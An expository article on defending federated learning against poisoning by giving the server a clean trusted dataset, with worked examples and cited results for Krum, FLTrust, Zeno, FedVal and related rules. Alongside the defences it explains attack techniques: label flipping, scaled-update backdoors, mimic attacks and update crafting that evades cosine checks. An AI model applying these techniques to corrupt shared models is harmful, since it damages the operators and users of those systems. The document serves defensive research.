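# Obtaining clean validation data for robust aggregation in federated learning under poisoning attacks

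## What is poisoned federated learning, and why would a server want clean data?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays where it was created, on many phones or in many hospitals or companies. The participants, called clients, train copies of the model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. In poisoned federated learning, some clients send changes meant to damage the model or plant a behaviour in it. The server cannot inspect the data behind a change, so it has little evidence of which changes are poisoned. One family of defences therefore gives the server a small dataset that it trusts to be clean and can use to judge the clients' changes.

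### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named federated learning and gave it its standard form in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had in mind phones, which hold plenty of private text and photographs. Training runs in rounds. In each round, the server sends the current global model to a random fraction of the clients. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data for a few passes and sends back the result. The server averages the results, weighting each by the client's number of examples, and the average becomes the next global model. This procedure is called Federated Averaging, or FedAvg.

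If w is the global model (a long list of numbers) and wᵢ is the model that client i ends up with, the client update is gᵢ = wᵢ − w. The aggregation rule is the procedure that combines the client updates into one change. FedAvg uses a weighted mean, g = Σ (nᵢ/N) gᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of examples on client i and N is the total. The server then moves the model to w + αg, where α is a step size. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) lists some early deployments: next-word prediction on Google's phone keyboard, credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank, and a drug-discovery project among more than ten pharmaceutical companies.

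Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single malicious client can set any weighted average of the clients' updates to any value it chooses. ("Byzantine" describes participants that may behave arbitrarily, whether through faults or malice.) Suppose ten clients of equal weight each send one number. Nine honestly send 1, and the tenth wants the average to be −5. It sends −59, because (9 − 59)/10 = −5. The tenth client must know the other nine numbers to hit its target exactly, but it can wreck the model without knowing them.

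### How clients poison a model

An attacker can corrupt either the training data or the model update. In data poisoning, the malicious client corrupts its local examples and then follows the normal training protocol. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, studied the simplest version, label flipping, which requires no knowledge of the model or tampering with the software. They split CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, among 50 clients and had the malicious ones relabel every dog as a cat. With 40% of the clients malicious, the final model recognised no dogs. Its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, so an operator watching only that figure could easily have missed the attack.

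In model poisoning, a malicious client sends whatever update it chooses, without having to train. This gives it at least as much power as data poisoning does, since it can compute the update that poisoned data would produce and send that. Cao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which manipulating updates directly did more damage than poisoning data.

Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack tries to raise the model's overall error rate. A targeted attack makes the model fail in a way the attacker has chosen and leaves its other behavior unchanged, as with the dogs above. A backdoor is a targeted attack tied to a trigger, such as a particular logo. The model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger, and then it gives the attacker's answer. To plant a backdoor, malicious clients add mislabeled examples containing the trigger to their training data. Averaging over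 many clients would dilute the effect, so in the Scaling attack they multiply their updates by a large factor before sending them.

Most of this work shares a threat model in which the server is honest but the attacker controls some of the clients, either by registering fake ones or by compromising real ones, and these clients can collude. Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge vary more. Tolpegin and colleagues assume that malicious clients know only their own data, whereas Cao and colleagues also test against an attacker who knows the aggregation rule and sees every client's data and updates. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, are a harder test of that defence.

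### Looking for outliers

The first defences replaced the mean with a statistic that a few extreme values cannot drag away. Three of them recur throughout the literature.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects a single client update and discards the rest. Let n be the number of clients and f the number of malicious ones the server wants to tolerate. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then selects the update with the smallest total. If the server instead used the distances to all the other updates, two colluding clients could control the selection. One could send an enormous update to pull the centre of the whole group far away, and the other could send an update at that shifted centre.

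*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two rules that treat each model parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value that the clients sent for that parameter. The trimmed mean drops the k largest and k smallest values and averages the rest.

In an example with seven clients and one parameter, five honest clients send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and two malicious ones send −40. The plain mean is about −10.7. The median is 0.9, the trimmed mean with k = 2 is about 0.87, and Krum with f = 2 picks the client that sent 0.9, so all three rules resist this attack.

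Now suppose four of the seven clients are malicious and all send −40, while the three honest clients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The median is −40. Krum also picks −40, because the four identical updates are at distance zero from one another. The trimmed mean is near −26. All three rules are designed to follow the majority, which is now malicious.

That is why the guarantees for these rules limit the number of malicious clients. Krum's proof requires 2f + 2 < n, where f of the n clients are malicious. The trimmed mean must cut at least as many values from each end as there are malicious clients, but fewer than half. In practice the server does not know how many clients are malicious. Better statistics cannot remove the limit, as *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) shows in a short proof. Half the clients report data that point to the answer −1, and half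 report data that point to +1. If the first half is honest, the algorithm must return something close to −1, and if the second half is honest, something close to +1. It receives the same reports in both cases, so it cannot do both.

Attackers can do some damage even when honest clients have a safe majority. Yin and colleagues showed that, for a standard class of problems, no algorithm can push the error below the order of a/√m + 1/√(mn), where a is the malicious share, m the number of examples per client and n the number of clients. Recruiting more clients shrinks the second term but not the first. An adaptive attacker can also do far more damage than my crude −40s. Cao and colleagues optimised an attack against Krum and raised the error of a Krum-trained digit classifier from 0.10 to 0.90, which is no better than guessing among ten digits.

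The theory of these rules is still developing. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the first proof of robustness for MultiKrum, an extension of Krum that practitioners often prefer.

Honest clients must also be the majority in each round, not just in the population. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, approximate how often this condition fails. If 20% of a large population is malicious and each round draws ten clients, the chance that at least half of the ten are malicious is about 3.3%. Over 200 independent rounds, this is nearly certain to happen at least once. Maric and Abbas stress that such a round voids the guarantee but does not necessarily ruin the model. However, *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) points out that when malicious updates are the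 majority, no rule that uses only that round's updates can reliably separate them from honest ones.

### Honest clients that look like attackers

The original proofs for Krum, the median and the trimmed mean also assume that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, so their updates cluster. This is seldom true in federated learning. Each phone holds its owner's photographs and writing, and McMahan and colleagues treated such non-IID data (short for "not independent and identically distributed") as a defining feature of the setting.

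Suppose a model has two parameters, one that matters for common classes and one that matters for a rare class. Nine clients hold only examples of common classes and send the update (1, 0). The tenth holds all the examples of the rare class and honestly sends (0, 1). The mean is (0.9, 0.1), so the model learns a little about the rare class. The median and the trimmed mean with k = 1 are both (1, 0), and Krum picks one of the nine identical updates, so all three rules discard the only information about the rare class. Excluding or down-weighting an honest client in this way is called false rejection. A malicious client trying to corrupt the second parameter could also send (0, 1), and the server could not distinguish the two cases from the ten updates alone.

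Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured the effect with no attacker present. They trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 20 clients and with some digits much rarer than others. When every client held a similar mix of digits, all the rules scored around 98%. When the mixes differed, plain averaging stayed at 98.75%, but Krum fell to 89.9% and the median to 80.4%. The Krum and median models had learned only the two or three most common digits.

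The "mimic" attack, from the same authors, exploits this weakness. Every malicious client copies the update of the same honest client, which over-represents that client's data. No filter can tell the copies from the original, because they are identical. With 5 malicious clients out of 25 and non-IID data, accuracy dropped to 37.3% with Krum and 64.3% with the median, while plain averaging reached 92.7%.

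These failures have partial remedies that need no clean data. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, in which the server averages the updates in small random groups and then applies the robust rule to the group averages, which resemble one another more than the individual updates do. However, one malicious client spoils its whole group, so groups of size s can multiply the malicious share by s. Another rule they tested, which limits how far any update can pull the result from a starting guess, kept 91.5% accuracy under the mimic attack. Non-IID data therefore do not defeat every rule of this kind, but Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that when client data differ, the malicious share that any method can tolerate falls below one half. A 2025 survey, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues' *On the Security and Privacy of Federated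 Learning*, also lists non-IID data among the conditions that undermine robust aggregation and make poisoning easier.

### What clean data would add

All the rules so far compare clients with one another. These comparisons can show what most clients sent, but not whether it improves the model at its task. Cao and colleagues describe this problem as the lack of a "root of trust", meaning that the server has no independent way to tell which update direction is right when every client could be malicious.

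A trusted set is any data that the server treats as clean and uses to judge client updates. It supplies evidence from outside the group. The theoretical case for it predates its use in federated learning. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied learning when half or more of the data are bad. The learner cannot settle on one answer, because of the symmetry described above, but in many problems it can produce a short list that contains a good one. The learner can then use a few verified examples to choose from the list. The number it needs grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, and is far smaller than the number needed to learn the answer from scratch.

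I would not rely too heavily on this result, because it requires the verified examples to come from the same distribution as the good data. That is hard for an operator to ensure without seeing the clients' data. The final answer is also only as good as the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced inaccurate lists, so learners that chose from them were inaccurate too. Yin and colleagues cautioned that the theory does not apply directly to distributed training. It still explains why a small trusted set might be worth having, since choosing an answer from a list takes less data than learning one. FLTrust, a rule from Cao and colleagues, applies a similar idea to client updates by comparing each one with an update that the server computes on its own clean data.

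People turn to federated learning because good data are hard to bring to one place, which makes it awkward for the server to need clean data of its own. McMahan and colleagues recommended it for tasks where data on devices are private or bulky and where real data train a better model than the substitutes in a data centre. They observed that chat messages do not read like Wikipedia and that people's phone photographs differ from those on a photo-sharing site. A server that could easily gather a large, representative, clean dataset would have much less need of the clients. Discussing federated learning on graphs in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) complain that many defences "unrealistically assume access to a clean validation set". The assumption is easier to defend when the set can be small, although someone still has to find the data.

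### Four kinds of data

In ordinary machine learning, a "validation set" is data for choosing settings, but papers on poisoning often use the term for data used to judge clients during training. A federated system with a trusted set involves four kinds of data, each with a different purpose.

| Data | Who holds them | What they are for |
|---|---|---|
| Client training data | Each client, privately | Producing the client updates |
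| Trusted set | The server, in the usual design | Judging client updates in each round |
| Tuning data | The operator or researcher | Choosing settings of the defence, such as a cut-off for rejecting an update |
| Final test set | The operator or researcher | Measuring the finished model, once |

Only the trusted set is used in the defence during training. The final test set must not be used in any earlier step. Tolpegin and colleagues, for instance, kept theirs disjoint from every client's data. If an operator picks the rejection cut-off that scores best on the test set, the reported accuracy will overstate how well the defence works.

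## How does an aggregation rule use clean data?

The simplest use of a trusted set is to test the global model on it after every round and keep the one with the lowest error. This does little against an attacker who poisons every round. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), which introduced the optimised attack on Krum, tested this defence with a neural network on MNIST. The attacks still raised the selected model's test error by 590% under Krum, 100% under the trimmed mean and 83% under the median. Rolling back after a sudden jump in training error would not have helped either, because the poisoned model kept improving from round to round, only less than it should have.

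More useful rules use the trusted set to evaluate each client update before averaging. The server can measure how an update changes the loss on clean data, compare the update's direction with that of an update computed on clean data, or weight each client by its performance on clean data. Measuring loss requires examples on which harmful updates noticeably raise the loss. Comparing directions requires a set that the server can train on for at least a step or two. If the weights depend on performance in each class, the set must include labelled examples of every class.

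An example with two parameters and four clients shows how the rules differ. Two honest clients send the updates (2, 1) and (1, −1), and two malicious clients send (−10, 1) and (0.5, 10). On the trusted set, raising the first parameter by 1 lowers the loss by 1, and the second parameter doesn't affect the loss. The plain average of the four updates is about (−1.63, 2.75), which lowers the first parameter and so raises the loss.

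### Measuring the loss

The loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce, and it falls as the model gives more probability to the right answers. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, proposed scoring each update by what it does to the loss on a few examples that the server holds. In terms of client updates, the score is

Score(g) = L(w) − L(w + αg) − ρ‖g‖²

where L is the loss on the server's examples, w the current model, α the step size and ‖g‖ the length of the update. The first two terms give the fall in loss if the server applied this update alone. The last term is a penalty on long updates, with ρ setting its strength. The server ranks the clients by score, discards the b lowest and averages the rest.

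With α = 1 and ρ = 0.05, the honest updates in the example score 1.75 and 0.90, and the malicious ones score −15.05 and −4.51. Without the penalty, (0.5, 10) would score +0.5 and appear slightly helpful, because its large change to the second parameter does not affect the loss. If b = 2, the server averages the two honest updates and gets (1.5, 0). If b were set to 1 in the expectation of only one malicious client, the server would also keep (0.5, 10) and get about (1.17, 3.33). Zeno therefore needs b to be at least the number of malicious clients, but it does not need an honest majority, and in principle one honest client is enough.

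Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers, 12 of them faulty, and scored the updates on only four images per round. The faulty workers trained on wrong labels in one test and reversed the sign of their updates in another. Zeno beat the plain average, the median and Krum in both tests, and it was the only rule that did not diverge in the sign-reversal test. Both faults are crude, and neither was designed to evade Zeno.

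The small number of images also understates how much clean data the method relies on. The server drew fresh images in every round, after the updates had arrived, so a malicious worker could not tailor its update to them. The convergence proof assumes that the loss on these images equals, on average, the loss on the whole training distribution. Even in the experiment where the workers held different data, the server had access to the entire dataset. That access is realistic for volunteer computing, where a coordinator hands out pieces of its own data, but a federated server does not have it.

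*Local Model Poisoning Attacks* adapted to federated learning an older defence that discards training examples if they make a model worse. For each client, the server computes the aggregate model with and without that client and compares the two on a fixed validation set, which in the paper was 100 MNIST images. Error-rate-based rejection (ERR) removes the c clients whose inclusion raises the error rate most. Loss-function-based rejection (LFR) does the same with the loss. The server has to supply c, an upper bound on the number of malicious clients.

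The test used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and a simple linear classifier. The entries below are error rates on the test set.

| Rule | No attack | Attack built for Krum | Attack built for trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Krum with ERR | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Krum with LFR | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Trimmed mean with ERR | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
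| Trimmed mean with LFR | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Median | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Median with ERR | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Median with LFR | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

LFR completely undid the trimmed-mean attack for both the trimmed mean and the median. ERR did much worse, likely because the error rate on 100 images changes only in steps of 0.01 and one client in 100 seldom changes a prediction, while the loss also reflects smaller shifts.

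With Krum, removing every client that either rule flagged lowered the error only to 0.48. Leaving out one client at a time is a poor test of Krum, because Krum keeps a single update. Leaving out a client whose update was not chosen usually changes nothing, and if the chosen update is malicious, leaving it out can let Krum choose a similar one from another malicious client.

In several cases the defence increased the error. The median's error under the Krum attack rose from 0.17 to 0.20 with LFR and to 0.21 with ERR, because the server had removed honest clients. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* also warns that both rules slow the model's adaptation to new data, since an update based on unfamiliar data can look harmful on the old validation set. Removing a fixed number of clients, c, in every round also means rejecting some honest ones whenever fewer than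 c clients are malicious.

### Comparing directions

Testing the loss for every client takes a lot of computation, because the server must run a different model on the trusted set each time. When steps are small, the server can instead compute once which direction lowers the loss on its clean data, then estimate the effect of each client update from how far it moves the model in that direction. This direction is the reference update, which is (1, 0) in the example.

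Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, used this shortcut for asynchronous training, in which the server applies each update as soon as it arrives. Comparing clients with one another is hopeless there. The server has only one update in hand, and several in a row may come from the same attacker. Zeno++ first rescales the arriving update g to the length of the reference update v. It then accepts g if

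γ⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −γε

where γ is the step size, ⟨v, g⟩ is the inner product, and ρ and ε are settings. Since g and v now have the same length, dividing through by γ‖v‖² turns the test into a cut-off on the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, g) ≥ ρ/γ − ε/‖v‖²

The cosine is 1 for two updates that point the same way, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for updates that point in opposite directions. In the example, the honest updates have cosines of 0.89 and 0.71 and the malicious ones have −0.995 and 0.05, so any cut-off between 0.05 and 0.71 separates them. If ε is above zero, the cut-off loosens as training converges and v shrinks. More malicious updates then pass, but the rescaling makes them short.

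A cut-off treats an update that barely passes the same as one that agrees closely with the reference. FLTrust, Cao et al.'s rule, instead uses the cosine similarity to set each update's weight. Its trusted set is called the root dataset, and each round goes as follows.

1. While the clients train, the server trains the global model w on the root dataset with the same procedure and obtains the reference update g₀.
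2. The server gives each client a trust score, TSᵢ = max(0, cᵢ), where cᵢ is the cosine between the client update gᵢ and g₀. An update that points away from the reference gets zero.
3. It rescales every client update to the length of the reference, ḡᵢ = (‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ.
4. It takes the weighted average g = Σ TSᵢ ḡᵢ / Σ TSᵢ and moves the model to w + αg.

Worked through for the four clients, with g₀ = (1, 0), this gives:

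| Client update | Cosine with (1, 0) | Trust score | Rescaled update | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), honest | 0.894 | 0.894 | (0.894, 0.447) | 54% |
| (1, −1), honest | 0.707 | 0.707 | (0.707, −0.707) | 43% |
| (−10, 1), malicious | −0.995 | 0 | (−0.995, 0.100) | 0% |
| (0.5, 10), malicious | 0.050 | 0.050 | (0.050, 0.999) | 3% |

The weighted average is about (0.79, −0.03). With the honest clients alone it would have been (0.81, −0.06), so the attack has almost no effect.

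The last client could have more effect by sending (1, 1) instead of (0.5, 10). It would then get the same trust score as the second honest client, and the result would be about (0.78, 0.17). The reference contains no information about the second parameter, so an attacker can match the reference on the first parameter and still shift the second. FLTrust limits how far each client can shift the result, but it does not prevent all manipulation. Clipping can also exclude honest clients' updates, since an update of (0, 1) from the only client with a rare class would get no weight.

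Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on five image datasets and one of smartphone motion data. By default, 20% of the clients were malicious and the root dataset had 100 examples, drawn at random from the same pool as the clients' data. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust had an error of 0.18 without an attack and 0.20 under an adaptive attack. The same attack raised FedAvg's error from 0.16 to 0.90, the error rate of random guessing, and the median's error to 0.82. The backdoor attack that multiplies its updates succeeded on 2% of images containing the trigger under FLTrust and on 96% under both the trimmed mean and the median. Across all six datasets, FLTrust's error under untargeted attacks was at most 0.04 above FedAvg's error without an attack.

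The rise from 0.18 to 0.20 is more informative than the comparison with FedAvg, which has no defence, but its weight as evidence depends on how strong the attack was. The attacker, who also knew the reference update, searched for the malicious updates that would push the model furthest in the wrong direction. The search tried only about a hundred random directions per malicious client in each round, in a space with one dimension for every parameter of the network. Cao and colleagues considered this enough for the attack to converge, but acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. *FedVal* (Valadi, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) cites later work by Kasyap and Tripathy in which attacks on a few key weights got past cosine-based defences. Such attacks are plausible because the cosine is calculated from the whole update, so changing a few parameters need not alter the cosine much.

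### Why the same data judge well but teach poorly

Cao and colleagues also removed or changed parts of FLTrust to see which mattered. They distributed MNIST images unevenly, with about half the images of each digit going to one tenth of the clients. The entries are error rates.

| Version | No attack | Adaptive attack | Backdoor attack with scaled updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
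| Training on the root dataset alone | 0.21 | does not apply | does not apply |
| Server's update added to the average, with trust score 1 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| No clipping of negative cosines | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| No rescaling | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The four-client example shows why clipping matters. Without it, the update (−10, 1) gets a weight of −0.995. This reduces the total weight that the server divides by, so the first parameter moves by about 3.5 instead of 0.79. If a second client sent the same update, the total would become negative and the first parameter would move by almost −10. Rescaling matters most against the backdoor attack, which relies on long updates.

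Training on the root dataset alone produced a model with four times FLTrust's error, although the same 100 images were good enough to protect FLTrust. A rough calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose every honest update, including the server's, is the sum of a shared useful part of length 1 and a random error of length 3 from the particular examples used. In a model with many parameters, independent random errors are almost at right angles to one another, so the cosine between the server's update and an honest client's is about 1/10. Two random directions in a space of a million dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.001, so even this poor reference easily separates honest updates from random ones.

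As a direction for training, the same reference is bad. Its cosine with the useful part is only 1/√10, or about 0.32. The average of 80 honest clients has a cosine of about 0.95, because their errors largely cancel. The server's error also does not cancel over time, since it trains on the same 100 images in every round and increasingly memorises them. Judging uses the reference only to choose among the clients' updates, and most of the information in the final step still comes from the clients. (Real attackers do not send random directions. One who can estimate the useful part can earn a good trust score, as the (1, 1) update did.)

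Xie and colleagues similarly concluded that Zeno++'s validation data is suitable for checking updates but not for training, because it is typically small and different from the training data.

The results are harder to explain for the version that adds the server's update to the average. Cao and colleagues say that the root dataset is small, and that giving the server a trust score of 1 reduces the honest clients' share. This explains the slight rise in error without an attack, from 0.05 to 0.07. It explains less well why the error reached 0.94 under the adaptive attack when it stayed at or below 0.10 under the other attacks. The result is still a good reason to keep the server's update out of the average.

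### Fitting the weights to performance

A single loss or cosine can hide what an update does for a small group of examples. FedVal breaks the loss down by class. The server runs each client's model on the trusted set and compares its loss on each class with the average over the clients. Client i's score is

Sᵢ = Σₖ [ Bₖ · s₁ · (L̄ₖ − Lₖ,ᵢ)/MADₖ + C · s₁ ]

where Lₖ,ᵢ is the client's loss on class k, L̄ₖ is the clients' average loss on that class, and MADₖ is a measure of the typical spread. The factor Bₖ = max(1, (L̄ₖ/L̄)^s₂) gives extra weight to classes on which the loss is above the overall average L̄. Each client's share of the aggregate is its score divided by the sum of all the scores.

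Valadi and colleagues set s₁ and C to 3. On a class with Bₖ = 1, an average client scores 9, a client whose loss is one typical spread below the average scores 12, and a client whose loss is three spreads above it scores 0. Suppose the loss on a neglected class is twice the overall average and s₂ is 3. Then Bₖ is 2³ = 8, and a client whose loss on this class is one spread below the average scores 24 points more than an average client, instead of 3 more. A client that holds the only examples of a rare class can therefore earn a large weight, whereas Krum or the median would discard its update.

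The server also tunes s₂ on the trusted set. In each round it tries the current value and the values 0.5 and 5 above and below it, and keeps the one that gives the lowest loss. The make-up of the trusted set therefore determines which classes the model favours. Valadi and colleagues used equal numbers of each class because they wanted a model that worked equally well on all of them.

Looking at each class separately helped most when client data were uneven. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, two of the ten classes were missing from 70% of the clients. The model learned those two classes under FedVal and partly learned them under LFR, but it ended with almost no accuracy on them under most of the other rules. On handwritten characters from 3,597 writers, accuracy on lowercase letters, the rarest group, was 53% with FedVal and 32% with FedAvg.

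FedVal also kept training successfully when 80% of the clients were malicious, whereas LFR and a version of Krum that averages several updates failed at 40%. LFR was at a disadvantage because Valadi and colleagues had set it to drop 40% of the clients in each round, and random sampling gave some rounds a larger malicious share than that. FedVal does not need an estimate of the number of malicious clients.

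The evidence for FedVal's security is weaker than these figures suggest, because the experiments did not include FLTrust, its closest rival, and used general attacks that were not optimised against FedVal's score. Valadi and colleagues mention a possible adaptive attack in which one malicious client sends a terrible model to worsen the average, so that its accomplices look good by comparison. They consider this mostly irrelevant for classification because the loss there has a limit, but cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, grows without limit as the probability given to the right answer approaches zero. An operator would have to cap it, as Valadi and colleagues suggest for other kinds of task.

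### What the trusted set buys

With a trusted set, the server no longer needs honest clients to outnumber malicious ones, either in the population or in a single round's sample. Zeno worked with 12 faulty workers out of 20. When 40% to 60% of clients were malicious, depending on the dataset, FLTrust's accuracy under adaptive attacks stayed close to that of FedAvg without an attack. Cao and colleagues also proved a bound on FLTrust's model error for any number of malicious clients, assuming the trusted set and the clients' data come from the same distribution.

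In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025), Minghong Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues argued that a clean validation set is often impractical, because the server can hardly know how the clients' data are distributed, and that holding one may itself infringe privacy. Fang was also joint first author of the FLTrust paper. Their alternative, FoundationFL, uses no clean data. The server builds two extreme updates, one from the largest value that any client sent for each parameter and one from the smallest. It finds the client update whose distance to the nearer extreme is greatest and adds several copies of it to the pool of client updates. It then applies the trimmed mean or the median to the enlarged pool. The copies make the pool more uniform, which is meant to make it harder to disguise malicious updates as natural differences between honest clients.

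Fang and colleagues tested FoundationFL on six datasets against 12 attacks and report that it clearly outperformed existing robust rules. They assume that most clients are honest, but the server chooses which update to copy from all the clients' updates, so it can copy a malicious one. Suppose five honest clients send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 for a single parameter, and two malicious clients send −40 and −20. The extremes are −40 and 1.4, and the value furthest from both is −20, so the server copies −20. With two copies, four of the nine values are malicious, and the median is still an honest 0.7. With four copies, six of the eleven are malicious, and the median is −20. This example applies the published formula to only one parameter, and nobody has tested the attack on a real model, but it shows that honest updates must outnumber the malicious updates and their copies combined.

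An operator that vets its clients, such as a group of hospitals, may be able to count on most of them being honest. An operator that accepts anonymous phones has less reason to, because an attacker can register as many fake clients as its resources allow.

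## Can the operator set aside or collect the data itself?

Every rule in the previous section requires the server to have a trusted set already. An operator can get one by collecting new examples or setting aside some it already has. Papers on these defences also describe holding out data for the server, but an operator cannot see every client's data as a researcher running a simulation can.

### Two meanings of "held out"

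Researchers usually simulate a federation by dividing one public dataset among imaginary clients. Cao and colleagues drew FLTrust's root dataset at random from the clients' pooled clean data, removed those examples from the clients, and treated that dataset as if the provider had collected it independently. Removing the examples keeps the two sets separate, but both still come from the same pool, which nobody holds in a real federation.

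A random draw matches the pool by construction. Let D be the pool of N examples, D₀ a random draw of m of them, and ∇ℓ(x) the gradient of the loss on example x for some fixed model. Averaged over all possible draws,

E[ (1/m) Σ ∇ℓ(x) over D₀ ] = (1/N) Σ ∇ℓ(x) over D

Apart from its sign and the step size, the right-hand side is the update that FedAvg would make if every client were honest and took one step on all its data. The server's reference update is therefore correct on average, and its only error comes from random sampling, which shrinks as m grows. An operator that collects its data elsewhere has a second error, the gap between the average gradient of its source and that of the clients. More data from the same source does not close this gap. In the experimental split, the gap is zero.

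In FLTrust's test on smartphone motion data, the server's data closely matched the clients' data. The dataset covers 30 real users, each of whom became a client, and the server's 100 examples came from their pooled recordings. The chance that a given user contributed none of those examples is about (29/30)¹⁰⁰, or 3%, so the server held recordings of nearly everyone whose updates it was judging. A real operator would have recordings of other people, who walk and carry their phones differently. A simulation could imitate this by reserving all the data from a few users for the server and using only the remaining users as clients.

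The split also leaves out the work of making the set clean. The researcher knows which clients will be malicious and draws only from unpoisoned data, and the dataset's creators have already labelled every example by one convention. Cao and colleagues also tried root datasets with too many examples of one class, but every example still came from the clients' pool.

### Collecting new examples

The most direct method is to pay people to label examples. Cao and colleagues suggest this for tasks such as recognising digits, where 100 labels may be enough. *RFLPA* (Mai, Yan and Pang, 2024), which presents a version of FLTrust that protects clients' updates with cryptography, describes about 200 samples as affordable for most organisations but gives no prices. The price depends on who can do the labelling. Almost anyone can label a digit, but Cao and colleagues also used tissue images from cancer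 patients, which a pathologist would have to label.

The operator relies on the labellers for correct labels, so it has to allow for their mistakes. If each worker mislabels 5% of the examples, a set of 100 will contain about five wrong labels. A majority vote among three workers would cut this to less than one, at three times the price, if their mistakes were independent. In practice, workers tend to mislabel the same ambiguous examples, so the gain is smaller. The operator also still has to obtain the images, and the set leaves out everyone whose images it cannot get.

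Employees can supply the raw examples too. According to Cao and colleagues, Google had its employees type on Gboard, its phone keyboard, to create a root dataset for next-word prediction. This takes staff time but no labelling, because the next word a person types is the label. The employer also knows who typed it. Such a set leaves out everyone the company does not employ, which for a keyboard can include children, retired people and speakers of languages that few employees know. People may also write differently when they know their employer is collecting the text.

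Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, list two further sources: data the institution already owns, and manually checked samples that people give with explicit consent. A hospital that coordinates a federation could use its own patients' scans. It has already paid to collect them, and its clinicians vouch for the diagnoses. These scans leave out the other hospitals' patients and scanners, and any disease the coordinating hospital seldom treats. Using them also favours that hospital, because updates that fit its data will get more weight.

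Samples given with consent can come from the clients' own population, but only from the people who agree. Suppose 20% of a keyboard's users write in a minority language, and 5% of them consent, compared with 20% of everyone else. The minority language will then make up about 6% of the trusted set. The people with the most sensitive data are probably the least willing to share it. The operator also has to pay to recruit contributors and check their samples. It cannot trust the labels they provide, because a malicious client can volunteer samples as easily as an honest one.

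Xiao and colleagues recommend standard cleaning for any such set: removing duplicates and suspicious samples, checking the labels, and refreshing the data from time to time. They also filter out outliers, but this can cause the same problem as the outlier-based aggregation rules. It may remove honest but unusual examples from the trusted set, leaving the server without the data it needs to recognise an honest client that holds many similar examples.

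Their default set has 3,000 samples. They call this consistent with typical choices and cite FLTrust, whose default was 100. At half a minute per example, one person can check 100 examples in under an hour, but 3,000 take 25 hours. The larger set also limits what the experiments can show. One of their datasets, CIFAR-10, has 60,000 images, and they simulated 40 clients, so the average client had at most 1,500 images. A server with 3,000 would hold at least twice as much data as the average client, and few operators have that much.

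### Keeping back pretraining data

Many operators now train a model centrally first and use federated learning only to adapt it. If the central data were clean, the operator can keep some of them as a trusted set with almost no extra effort. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) tested this option in a summer school tutorial.

They started with a small network pretrained on photographs and trained it centrally to recognise ten kinds of drawing, such as circles, stars and clouds. The drawings came from Quick, Draw!, a collection of sketches made in an online game. Central training used the first 5,000 drawings of each kind, and the model reached 97.50% accuracy on those kept for testing. Ten clients then trained only the last layer, about 1.3% of the network's parameters, for 50 federated rounds. Each client had between 1,015 and 1,890 drawings from a later part of the collection,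 in uneven mixes.

The root set contained 1,000 drawings from the central stage, 100 of each kind. None of these drawings were in the clients' data or among the 5,000 used for evaluation. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran two attacks, first with FedAvg and then with FLTrust, which used the root set. In the label-flipping attack, malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts. In the backdoor attack, they added a small white pattern to a corner of 20% of their training drawings and labelled these as donuts. The entries below show the percentage of circles (for label flipping) or of drawings with the pattern (for the backdoor) that the final model classified as donuts.

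| Malicious clients | Label flipping, FedAvg | Label flipping, FLTrust | Backdoor, FedAvg | Backdoor, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 12.6 | 0.8 | 21.9 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 31.3 | 4.0 |
| 100% | 97.8 | 97.8 | 54.7 | 50.2 |

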